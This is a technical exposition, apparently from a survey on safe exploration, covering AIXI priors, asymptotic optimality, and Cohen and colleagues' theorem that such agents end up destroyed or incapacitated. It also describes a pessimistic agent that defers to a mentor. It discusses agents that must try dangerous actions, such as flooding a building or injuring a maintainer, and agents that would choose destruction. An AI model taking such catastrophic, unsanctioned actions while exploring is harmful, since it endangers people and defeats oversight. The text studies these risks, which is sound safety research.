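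A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, cannot separate good policies from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because any other policy that does better in one environment does worse in another. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

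These priors are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, but they are hard to exclude. AIXI measures the simplicity of a world-model by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. In pure prediction, the choice of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. Requiring that short programs can translate between AIXI's language and an ordinary one would still allow some dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translation the other way mainly requires a description of the dogma, which is short if the dogma is "always take action 0". Someone would also have to decide which language counts as ordinary.

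The prior matters less in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can recover from every mistake. There, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually does as well as possible if its effective horizon keeps growing. For general environments, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests extra exploration as a partial remedy, such as Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly picks a world-model at random, according to the posterior probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. This would eventually overturn a false dogma, but if the dogma were correct, the agent would discover this by falling into a trap.

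### Survival as evidence of safety

An agent can also become too confident, because it never observes its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this using AIXI, whose world-models may give the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent has died and so receives no observation. They proved that, for an agent that maximises value, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

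An agent's true environment might carry a 1% risk of death at every step, while a twin environment is identical except that the agent always survives. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the safe twin by 1/0.99, which compounds to a factor of about 150 after 500 steps. Only the agent's death would favour the risky environment, but the agent cannot update its beliefs after it dies. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying at the next step tends to zero as it keeps surviving, whatever the true risk.

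If each step carries a 1% risk of death, only about one agent in 150 survives for 500 steps. Survival is evidence of safety, and the survivor has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its evidence comes only from its own life. Someone watching all 150 agents would see nearly every one die and could estimate the risk accurately.

The result applies only to the actions the agent takes. Suppose AIXI can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so its experience doesn't show whether the fall is deadly, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it. It can therefore stay cautious about an action it has never tried even after it loses its caution about a risk it takes every day.

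Martin and colleagues also found that an agent's attitude to death can depend on the range of rewards its designers choose. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but death has a built-in value of 0 that does not shift with the rewards. Death is therefore the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they are all negative. In the second case, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can.

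### Priors that no agent can learn its way out of

One might hope that a sufficiently patient agent could overcome a poor prior by studying the world for long enough. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, has explained why traps usually prevent this. Her measure of success is Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior:

Σ_ν w(ν) × [ V*(ν) − V(π, ν) ]

Here w(ν) is the prior probability of ν, V*(ν) is the highest value any policy can have in ν from the start, and V(π, ν) is the value of the agent's policy π from the same point. A prior is learnable if some algorithm makes this average tend to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. As γ rises, the value lost during any fixed period of study becomes a shrinking share of the total, so only lasting damage matters in the limit.

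Hutter's example of N actions, only one of which ever earns a reward, gives a learnable prior. If that action gives a reward of 1 every time, trying the actions in turn leads to a regret of at most 1 − γᴺ⁻¹, which tends to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In Heaven or Hell, suppose button A is the good one with probability 0.9. The best policy is to press A, and its Bayesian regret is 0.1 however patient the agent is. Kosoy concludes that a prior containing traps is in general unlearnable, and that the only obvious standard left is to come close to Bayes-optimality. This supports the objection that opened the section, although Kosoy adds that even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy can be computationally very hard.

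Some priors with traps are learnable, because the agent has a safe way to find out where the traps are. The footbridge is one example, if the robot knows that unloaded crossings are safe. It can cross unloaded 50 times and count the creaks. It will hear 10 on average if the planks are sound and 30 if they are rotten. If it calls the bridge rotten after 20 or more creaks, it will be wrong about once in a thousand times in either case. At γ = 0.9999, the robot loses at most 0.5% of the total value by spending those 50 steps on testing. With more crossings and a higher γ, both the chance of error and the loss tend to zero.

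Heaven or Hell has no test like the unloaded crossing. People often rely on such tests, as Kosoy points out, but the robot can use this one only because it already knows the test is safe. Kosoy suggests starting with actions that designers know to be safe, and using what the agent learns from them to establish that others are safe too.

### Choosing a good prior

A defender of Bayes-optimality can accept all these results and reply that designers should choose a good prior, since nothing forces them to use a dogmatic one. People are confident that the laws of physics will be the same tomorrow without running dangerous experiments to check. If a prior expresses everything the designers know, then by their own judgment no policy does better on average than the Bayes-optimal one.

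Cohen replies to this argument that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so we can infer little about how much an agent will explore or learn from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal. Such an agent will probably make a better trade-off between learning and safety than one that insists on trying everything, but it is not guaranteed to make the right one. Cohen would still use a Bayes-optimal agent, and would give it a mentor who can guide it towards situations where the trade-off is less severe.

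Cohen's answer is convincing for dangers that nobody has listed. Designers can check how much weight a prior gives to a particular disaster only if they have thought of it. Otherwise they must trust a general principle such as simplicity, and a simple world may still contain traps. Genewein and colleagues are right that AIXI settles the trade-off implicitly, in the sense that its formula always produces a decision, but the prior determines whether that decision is cautious or reckless. They accept that the choice of programming language may matter in practice, and suggest that training on as much data from interesting sources as possible may be the remedy. This should help with dangers that the data reveal.

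Another response is to stop requiring a single prior, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) do in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They separate ordinary uncertainty, where there are reasonable grounds for choosing probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where there are none. Their agent averages over ordinary uncertainty and assumes the worst about the Knightian kind. In simple choice problems without changing states, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents.

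Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep a single prior but design it to make the agent cautious. The agent's world-models allow rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever lowers a plan's value to −1, even if the plan otherwise earns the maximum reward. When its best plan is worth −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor. The prior determines when the agent defers, but the agent still depends on the mentor to choose what to do next.

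## Why an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy ends up destroyed or disabled

A Bayes-optimal agent may be cautious or reckless depending on its prior, so one might prefer a standard that does not involve priors. The main candidate is asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in every environment of a class, an agent eventually does as well as is still possible from the situation it has reached. Leike compared the known standards for general environments and concluded that only this one was achievable, not trivially easy, and independent of a prior. Cohen and colleagues later proved that, under one assumption about the world, an agent that meets this standard either gets destroyed or loses the power to destroy itself.

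### Strong and weak versions

Let hₜ be the history before step t, and let V*(ν, hₜ) be the highest value that any policy can have in environment ν from that point on. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced two versions of the standard. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment ν in the class,

V*(ν, hₜ) − V(π, ν, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

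It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the agent's life so far tends to zero:

(1/t) × Σₖ [ V*(ν, hₖ) − V(π, ν, hₖ) ] → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

The sum runs over steps k from 1 to t. From here on, the class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and lever 0 gives the same reward with probability 1/3. The best policy always pulls lever 1 and has a value of 2/3. Suppose an agent pulls lever 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and lever 1 at all other steps. It pulls lever 0 only 20 times in the first million steps, so its average gap tends to zero and it meets the weak standard on this machine. It fails the strong standard because the pulls of lever 0 never end, and with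 a discount factor of 0.9, each one reduces value by at least 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033.

Now suppose the agent pulls lever 0 with probability 1/t at step t. The gap itself tends to zero, as the strong standard requires. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will still pull lever 0 infinitely often. A strongly optimal agent can therefore keep exploring forever, as long as its chance of exploring at each step shrinks to zero.

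Lattimore and Hutter proved that a strongly optimal policy must use randomness, at least for discount functions that a program can compute. In their example, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent about to play "down" three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36, so a deterministic policy could be strongly optimal only if it stopped making such runs after some step T. A second world is identical up to step T, but in it a later run of three downs unlocks a reward of 1 for the third "down" and every "down" after it. Playing "down" forever would have a value of 0.81 in that world, but the policy no longer plays three downs in a row, so it never unlocks the reward and its value is at most 0.5.

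### A ruined agent passes the test

Both formulas evaluate the agent only from its current history, so a ruined agent passes, just as the destroyed delivery robot did in the earlier comparison. The standard can also require an agent to risk ruin. Suppose an agent can safely earn 0.5 at every step, or can open a door that leads to a reward of 1 forever in one possible world and 0 forever in another. An agent that never opens the door fails the standard because its gap in the first world stays at 0.5, while an agent that opens it passes in both worlds. The standard therefore requires the agent to open the door even if the first world has a probability of one in a billion.

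Theorists have long known about this problem. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent counts as optimal once it has walked into a "hell" it cannot leave, and they thought this was unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this problem as one reason researchers usually assume ergodicity. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of general learning agents, concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure when there are traps.

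Leike proved that an agent whose expected gap tends to zero also has sublinear regret if the environment satisfies the recoverability condition, which rules out traps, and the discount function meets some mild requirements. Under these conditions, an agent that learns to do well from wherever it has ended up also does well overall.

Cohen and colleagues warn against treating ergodicity, the assumption that the world has no traps, as a harmless simplification. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its designers left out the possibility of catastrophic failure.

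### Agents that meet the standard

According to Leike, an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, and each time for an entire effective horizon, because a better reward may lie at the end of a long path that opened only recently. Occasional random actions are not enough. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and some feature of the world is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent will almost surely explore at those steps only finitely many times, and perhaps never.

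Three agents explore well enough to satisfy some version of the standard in general environments:

- Thompson sampling, the method of acting on a randomly drawn world-model, keeps each model for one effective horizon before drawing again.
- BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, but switches to a burst of pure information-gathering whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount. This threshold falls over time.
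- Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", considers information-gathering expeditions of every length. The more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to take the next step of it.

BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling has a different property, optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to tend to zero. The paper shows that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal but leaves open whether it is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues list it as such. A Thompson sampler that starts an exploratory detour is committed to finishing it, and in the paper's example this opens a gap of at least 0.045 infinitely often when the discount factor is 0.9.

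Inq avoids this problem by deciding afresh at every step whether to continue. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that Inq is strongly optimal if its effective horizon is bounded. It was the first agent known to meet this standard for all computable environments. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount of information to gain, and its probability of exploring therefore tends to zero.

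All three agents hold Bayesian beliefs, but none always takes the Bayes-optimal action. Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal over all computable environments, because such an agent eventually stops exploring.

No ordinary computer could run a strongly optimal agent. For any deterministic policy that a program can follow, Lattimore and Hutter describe a world that runs the same program and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the program's. The policy therefore gets 0 forever, although 1 was always available. Cohen and colleagues say that a simple modification extends the argument to randomised policies. Unlimited computation therefore makes it possible to guarantee strong asymptotic optimality, but the guarantee does not include the agent's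 survival.

### The theorem and its terms

The theorem is about events, which are sets of never-ending histories, such as all those in which a delivery robot falls down a flight of stairs. A context is a set of finite histories that a program can recognise, such as all those in which the robot's latest picture shows the top of the stairs.

An event E is accessible infinitely often if there are a context τ, a deterministic policy that a program can follow, a number of steps k and a probability ε greater than 0, such that:

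1. τ occurs infinitely often.
2. Whenever τ occurs, following the policy for the next k steps would make E happen with probability greater than ε.

If the robot keeps returning to the top of the stairs, and driving forward for five steps would always carry at least a 1% risk of a fall, then the fall is accessible infinitely often. An event that is not accessible infinitely often becomes inaccessible, though it may still be possible. For example, if somebody adds padding after each visit so that the risk of a fall halves every time, the risk eventually drops below any fixed ε but never reaches zero.

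The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Formally, in the true environment μ, V(π, μ, hₜ) eventually stays below 1 by some fixed margin, with probability 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as in an environment that gives a reward of 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth. Without this assumption, an agent could receive nearly the maximum reward forever and safely stop exploring, because no untested action could be much better.

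Under the No Heaven assumption, Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible. The result for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent is slightly weaker, because E either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible only if the context in which it is accessible occurs on a positive fraction of all steps in the long run, so a danger that arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not count.

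### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step of the proof is the Try Everything lemma. By this lemma, if a context occurs infinitely often, then for any deterministic policy that a program can follow and any number of steps m, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps from that context infinitely often.

Suppose the robot drives off the top of the stairs three times, survives, and never does it again, although it keeps returning to the top. Suppose also that its value never rises above 0.9. Now imagine another world that is identical to the real one until the robot drives off a fourth time, and from then on gives a reward of 1 forever. This world is computable, because its program needs only the program for the real world, a way to recognise the stairs and a counter.

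As long as the robot avoids a fourth attempt, the two worlds give it the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so it behaves the same way in both. In the imagined world, it returns to the stairs infinitely often. Each time, driving off would give it a value of 1, but its actual value is at most 0.9, so the gap is at least 0.1 infinitely often. But a strongly optimal agent's gap must tend to zero in every computable world, including this one. The robot must therefore make a fourth attempt.

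The fourth attempt rules out that world, but not the one in which the fifth attempt brings the reward. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the robot must keep trying forever.

For policies longer than one step, the proof uses induction. Suppose the agent completes the first m − 1 steps of a policy infinitely often, but the whole policy only n times. Consider a world that gives the maximum reward forever once the policy has been completed n + 1 times. The agent is then one step away from this reward infinitely often but never takes that step, so the gap between its performance and the best policy's again does not shrink to zero.

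A Bayes-optimal agent can give these imagined worlds tiny probabilities and ignore them. Asymptotic optimality does not allow this, because it requires success in each world separately, however improbable. For example, an agent that uses Thompson sampling will eventually draw an imagined world and act as if it were true, because that world's posterior probability does not shrink to zero while the agent leaves it untested.

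The theorem holds because, if E is accessible infinitely often, the agent must infinitely often follow the policy that risks E, and each time E happens with probability at least ε. After N separate runs, the probability that E has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 0.01, this bound is about 37% after 100 runs and 0.004% after 1,000. For any positive ε, the bound tends to zero as N grows, though more slowly if ε is smaller.

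Leike had already stated the idea informally in 2016, in words suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Leike and colleagues explained that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". The later theorem gives a precise assumption and a proof, and it covers any event, including the agent flooding the building or injuring the person who maintains it.

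### Destroyed or incapacitated

If E is the event that the agent is destroyed, the theorem implies that the agent will be destroyed or that its destruction will become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because any simple definition has awkward cases. For example, an agent might run a copy of itself on another machine, and some people would say that it had survived the loss of the original. To show that a formal definition exists in principle, they suggest the set of histories after which a particular person, shown the record, would very probably say that the agent had been destroyed.

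They call the alternative to destruction "incapacitation". A chess program that cannot destroy itself hasn't lost anything, but a person or an autopilot normally has many ways to destroy itself, and losing them all would mean losing a great deal of other power too. They point out that mental hospitals regard even a pen as something a patient could use to destroy themselves, so an agent that could not damage itself with anything around it would be able to do very little.

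This is convincing for an agent locked in a bare room, but "incapacitated" is an interpretation, not part of the proof. The theorem does not specify how destruction becomes inaccessible. An agent might keep adding armour and backups until no plan of any fixed length had even an ε chance of destroying it. It would then count as incapacitated despite being more capable than before. But it would have to survive its own experiments long enough to do this, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

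The theorem also doesn't establish when the destruction will happen. Suppose an agent tries a certain action with probability 1/t at step t, and each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction. Its chance of surviving T steps is about T to the power −0.01, which falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ steps. At a million steps per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. If every danger were like this, the result would matter little in practice.

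But an agent has the most to learn when it is new, so that is when it explores most. Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps, and averaged over 20 runs, they did worse than Mentee, the agent proposed in the same paper, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In earlier tests without traps, Cohen and colleagues had found that Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a grid of 400 cells because they kept seeking out cells they had not visited, the same habit that led them into traps on the 100-cell grid.

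### Worlds whose laws change tomorrow

The proof relies on very implausible worlds, such as one where falling downstairs is harmful the first three times but brings endless reward the fourth. A critic could say that the theorem shows only that it is a bad idea to demand success in every computable world, including those whose laws of physics change tomorrow.

Cohen partly accepts this. The true environment does have a best policy, and an agent could in principle follow it without any dangerous tests. But Cohen replies that people are only fairly sure of the laws of physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it. A society that slowed research in some field because a discovery might be catastrophic would be choosing safety over knowledge.

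The objection removes part of the problem. If the agent knows that the world's rules are fixed and that each action always has the same result, it needs to try each action only once. But an asymptotically optimal agent must still open the door that leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, since both outcomes are possible under fixed rules. Narrowing the class of worlds makes the agent safe only if it rules out the possibility that an untried, dangerous action is the best one, and someone would have to know enough about the dangerous actions to rule that out.

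Cohen and colleagues regard the problem as fundamental because their result holds for any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. They chose such a broad class of environments because a result limited to small worlds with a finite number of states would leave hope that the difficulty would disappear as AI improved, as crashes by self-driving cars might.

### Exploring where nothing permanent can go wrong

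The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees with much of the paper but argues that some exploration can still be safe. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can look for actions whose outcomes are uncertain but which it is confident will do no permanent harm. For example, Shah often tries new foods without knowing whether they will taste good, but very confident that they are not poisonous. Shah suggests calling this "model-based exploration" because it is quite different from what "exploration" usually means in reinforcement learning.

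This is compatible with the theorem, because an agent that explores in this way isn't asymptotically optimal. It will never taste some mushrooms, and in some computable world one of them is the best thing it could eat. The agent gives up the guarantee of learning the best policy for a better chance of survival, which is usually a good trade.

The agent's confidence may not be justified, because a Bayesian agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong indefinitely. Shah can trust the food in a shop because other people have eaten it and shops remove products that make customers ill. An agent without such evidence may be equally confident and wrong. Shah also accepts that an agent that must never break a safety rule, even while learning, needs a mentor who already knows how to keep the rule.

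Cohen takes the stricter view that exploration is not safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted party. Cohen and colleagues compare this to bringing up children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from most mistakes, and they accept the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. By the time the child grows up, its beliefs should be accurate enough for it to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

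### Which guarantees are still possible

For an agent that has to survive in a world with traps, the theorem rules out asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that the agent will eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. Theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, because no past mistake counts against the agent, but it is still too strong for an agent that has to survive.

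Weakening the goal further by comparing the agent only with policies that have short programs does not help in Heaven or Hell. "Press A" and "press B" are both very short programs, and no agent can be sure of matching the better one. The agent must be able to match the comparison policy without guessing. A mentor's policy can meet this condition, because the agent can ask the mentor what to do.

The theorem does not apply to Bayes-optimal agents, which may decline a dangerous test, or to agents that only have to do as well as a mentor. Cohen and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee for general environments that was stronger than matching a benchmark such as a mentor's performance and did not lead to destruction or incapacitation. They left finding one as an open problem.

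## Planning for the worst of the plausible worlds

An agent that relies on a mentor still needs one rule for choosing its own actions and another for deciding when to ask. Cohen and Hutter propose a "pessimistic agent" that has both. It takes the world-models it finds most plausible, plans for the worst of them, and hands control to the mentor when the mentor might do much better.

### How the agent plans

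At every time step, the agent repeats the same procedure:

1. It updates the posterior probabilities of its world-models and ranks the models from most to least probable.
2. It works down the ranking, adding models to a set until their total probability exceeds β, the pessimism level. The designers fix β in advance, somewhere between 0 and 1.
3. For every deterministic policy, it finds the lowest value the policy has in any world-model in the set. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
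4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value and, unless it decides to ask the mentor, takes that policy's next action.

In symbols, if M is the set of world-models after history h, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

min over ν in M of V(π, ν, h)

Suppose a delivery robot has three world-models of a new footbridge. The bridge is steel with probability 0.70, sound timber with probability 0.25, and rotten timber with probability 0.05. A bold policy uses the bridge for every delivery. Its value is 0.9 if the bridge is steel or sound timber, and 0 if it is rotten, because the first crossing destroys the robot. A plain policy always takes the long way round and has a value of 0.5 in all three worlds.

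A Bayes-optimal robot is bold, because the bold policy's average value is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The pessimistic robot's choice depends on β:

| β | Worlds in the set | Lowest value, bold | Lowest value, plain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | steel | 0.9 | 0.5 | bold |
| 0.90 | steel, sound timber | 0.9 | 0.5 | bold |
| 0.96 | all three | 0 | 0.5 | plain |

The switch is abrupt because probabilities affect only which worlds enter the set. The robot ignores the rotten bridge at β = 0.94, but at β = 0.95 it judges every plan to cross as if the bridge were sure to collapse.

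The worlds in the set always have a total probability above β, and the worlds outside it cannot contribute less than 0 to a policy's average value. That average is therefore at least β times the policy's pessimistic value. At β = 0.90, the bold policy's average must be at least 0.81, and it is 0.855.

Evidence can change the robot's decision without a dangerous test. If an inspector's report cuts the probability of rotten timber to 0.03, steel and sound timber have a combined probability of 0.97. That fills the set at β = 0.96 without rotten timber, so the robot crosses.

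### When the agent asks its mentor

An agent that plans for the worst case will avoid most experiments, so it needs another way to learn about unfamiliar actions. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor and a second set of hypotheses called mentor-models. Each mentor-model is a possible policy for the mentor. The agent updates the probabilities of the mentor-models by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the mentor acted.

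To decide whether to ask the mentor to choose the next action, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their posterior probabilities. It calculates X, the value of the sampled mentor policy in the sampled world, and Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It asks if X > Y + Z, where Z is random positive noise, or if Y = 0.

The robot with β = 0.96 plans to use the detour, so Y is 0.5. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that its mentor, a person with a remote control, would use the bridge and a 40% chance that the mentor would take the detour. Suppose also that the noise is uniform between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example. With probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, the robot samples a mentor who would use the bridge and a world where the bridge is safe. Then X is 0.9, and the noise is smaller than the gap of 0.4 with probability 0.2. No other combination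 gives an X above 0.5, so the robot asks with probability 0.57 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11.

If the mentor then drives across and the robot receives a reward, the robot rules out the rotten-bridge model, which predicted no reward. After this trial, which the robot would never have made on its own, its posteriors are about 0.74 for steel and 0.26 for sound timber, and it will cross by itself from then on. However, a world-model in which the bridge collapses on the second crossing would still fit this result, and if that model had enough probability, the robot would keep taking the detour.

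The robot with β = 0.90 already has a pessimistic value of 0.9, and neither mentor-model gives a higher value, so it never asks. In general, the agent could adopt any policy it can attribute to the mentor, so X can exceed Y only when the mentor's policy has a higher value in the sampled world than in the worst world in the set. The agent asks because its plausible worlds differ in what would happen if it followed the mentor's policy.

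The noise must sometimes be arbitrarily small, so that the agent eventually asks the mentor even if the mentor's advantage is slight, as long as it lasts. It must also sometimes be greater than 1, so that the agent always has some chance of acting for itself. With noise between 0 and 2, the agent acts for itself at least half the time, unless its pessimistic value is 0.

The rule for Y = 0 covers situations in which every policy might be disastrous. In Heaven or Hell, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the world where button A is good and 0.4 to the world where button B is good. If β is 0.7, both worlds are in the set. Each button is worth 0 in one of these worlds, so the agent asks. If β is 0.5, only the more probable world is in the set, and the agent may press A.

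This result depends on restricting the planner to deterministic policies. A coin toss between the buttons is worth 0.5 in both worlds, so a planner that could randomise would have a pessimistic value of 0.5 and might toss the coin instead of asking. Cohen and Hutter justify the restriction on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal. That is true in any single world, but it can fail when the planner takes a minimum over several worlds. The restriction is useful here because it makes the agent ask when any choice of its own might be ruinous.

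### Why the real rewards must stay above zero

Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive constant. For example, the designers might give rewards between 0.01 and 1. A policy's value is a weighted average of rewards, so its true value would then be at least 0.01.

Without this assumption, the agent might ask forever. If a broken scoring device gave a reward of 0 at every step, every policy would have a true value of 0, and the agent's pessimistic value would stay at 0. With the assumption, the pessimistic value of the agent's actual behavior approaches its true value, so it eventually rises above 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, an agent following the Y = 0 rule asks only finitely many times.

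The agent's world-models must still be able to predict a reward of 0, because that is how the agent represents a disaster. If no model could predict a reward below 0.01, Y would never be 0, and the agent would never ask on that basis. The assumption also allows real traps, since a trap that gives a reward of 0.01 forever is nearly as bad as one that gives 0.

### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

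The performance results also need realisability, and they need the mentor's real policy to be among the agent's mentor-models. Let μ be the true environment, hₜ the history before step t, πᵝ the policy the agent chooses for itself and πᵐ the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1,

lim inf [ V(πᵝ, μ, hₜ) − V(πᵐ, μ, hₜ) ] ≥ 0 as t → ∞

For any margin, however small, there is a time after which the agent's policy never does worse than the mentor's by more than that margin, though it may do better.

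The proof first shows that each world-model either comes to agree with the true environment about the future, given how the agent actually behaves, or loses all its posterior probability. Eventually the agent's set contains only models that agree in this way. The agent is then no longer unduly pessimistic on the path it follows, although its models may remain badly wrong about actions that neither it nor the mentor takes.

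Now suppose the mentor's policy stays better by some fixed amount, say 0.07. The true world-model and the true mentor-model always keep some probability, so the agent keeps sampling them together, and sometimes the noise is small enough for it to ask the mentor. If the advantage persists, it may ask again at each of the following steps. Over infinitely many opportunities, it will see runs of the mentor's behaviour of any given length. Its plausible worlds then agree about what the mentor's next k actions would lead to, for any k.

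If the mentor's advantage came from those k steps, the agent would know about it and take the same actions, because they would raise its pessimistic value. The advantage must therefore lie more than k steps ahead, whatever k is. But when k is large enough, discounting makes all the rewards beyond k steps worth less than the advantage, and this contradiction proves the theorem. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, all rewards more than 30 steps ahead are worth at most 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, which is less than an advantage of 0.07.

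The argument gives no useful estimate of how long the agent takes to learn. Suppose the true world-model keeps a probability of 0.3 and the true mentor-model 0.2. An advantage of 0.07 exceeds the noise 3.5% of the time, so the argument guarantees only a 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.035 = 0.0021 chance of asking at each step. At that rate, the probability of thirty questions in a row is below 10⁻⁸⁰. A real agent might ask far more often, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite-time bounds, but knew of none for the performance of agents in general environments.

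Like asymptotic optimality, the formula compares the two policies only from the agent's current history, so an agent already in a trap meets the standard easily. The performance theorem therefore needs a separate safety theorem that bounds the chance that the agent itself causes something that has never happened before.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the probability of the agent asking the mentor tends to 0. Their catching-up argument applies to every pair of a world-model and a mentor-model that keeps some probability, whether or not the pair is true. In the long run, then, the value under any such pair is not noticeably higher than what the agent expects from its own policy. The agent asks only when a sampled value exceeds that expectation plus the noise, which rarely happens because the noise is always positive. Pairs that lose their probability are seldom sampled.

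The agent may keep asking forever even if its probability of asking tends to 0. If it asks with probability 1/t at step t, it will ask about 14 times on average in the first million steps and will never stop. The mentor therefore has to remain available, though the agent will ask less and less often.

### A mentor who flips coins

An agent that only imitated its mentor could also be expected to match the mentor while asking for help less and less. The pessimistic agent may do better than its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter give a simple case in which it does. The available actions are heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so the mentor's policy has a value of 0.75.

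Even a very pessimistic agent does not behave just like the mentor. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether it would as β approaches 1, but they proved that at any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is greater than one half with probability 1.

The proof relies on the agent having to match the mentor at nearly every step, not just on average. As the agent stops asking, its behaviour becomes almost deterministic. Suppose it alternated between heads and tails. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value would be about 0.763 when heads came next and about 0.737 when tails came next. Its value would therefore be below the mentor's 0.75 at every other step, forever, which the performance theorem rules out. To avoid this, the agent must play heads more than half the time.

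An observer could therefore tell the agent from its mentor. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the coin is equally likely to be fair or slightly biased towards heads. If that bias is small enough, an observer watching the agent will, with probability 1, eventually be 99% sure that the coin is not fair. If the mentor made every choice, the chance of ever reaching that wrong conclusion would be at most 1 in 99. So β does not measure how closely the agent resembles its mentor.

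In this example the difference is welcome, because heads is plainly better. But an agent can also combine familiar actions into sequences that its mentor would almost never produce. The mentor chooses heads half the time, so the probability that it would choose heads 100 times in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰.

For complex environments, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument that the agent would outperform a human mentor. An agent with β close to 0 acts on its single most probable world-model and should usually outperform a person, and they expect performance to decline gradually as β rises. To judge an agent with β = 0.99, they suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and they hesitantly answer "very often".

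This may be too generous when a plan relies on many patterns at once. If ten independent patterns are each 99% likely to be real, there is only about a 90% chance that all ten are. An agent with β = 0.99 would have to consider worlds in which at least one of them fails. Cohen has acknowledged that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe.

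### Other ways of being careful

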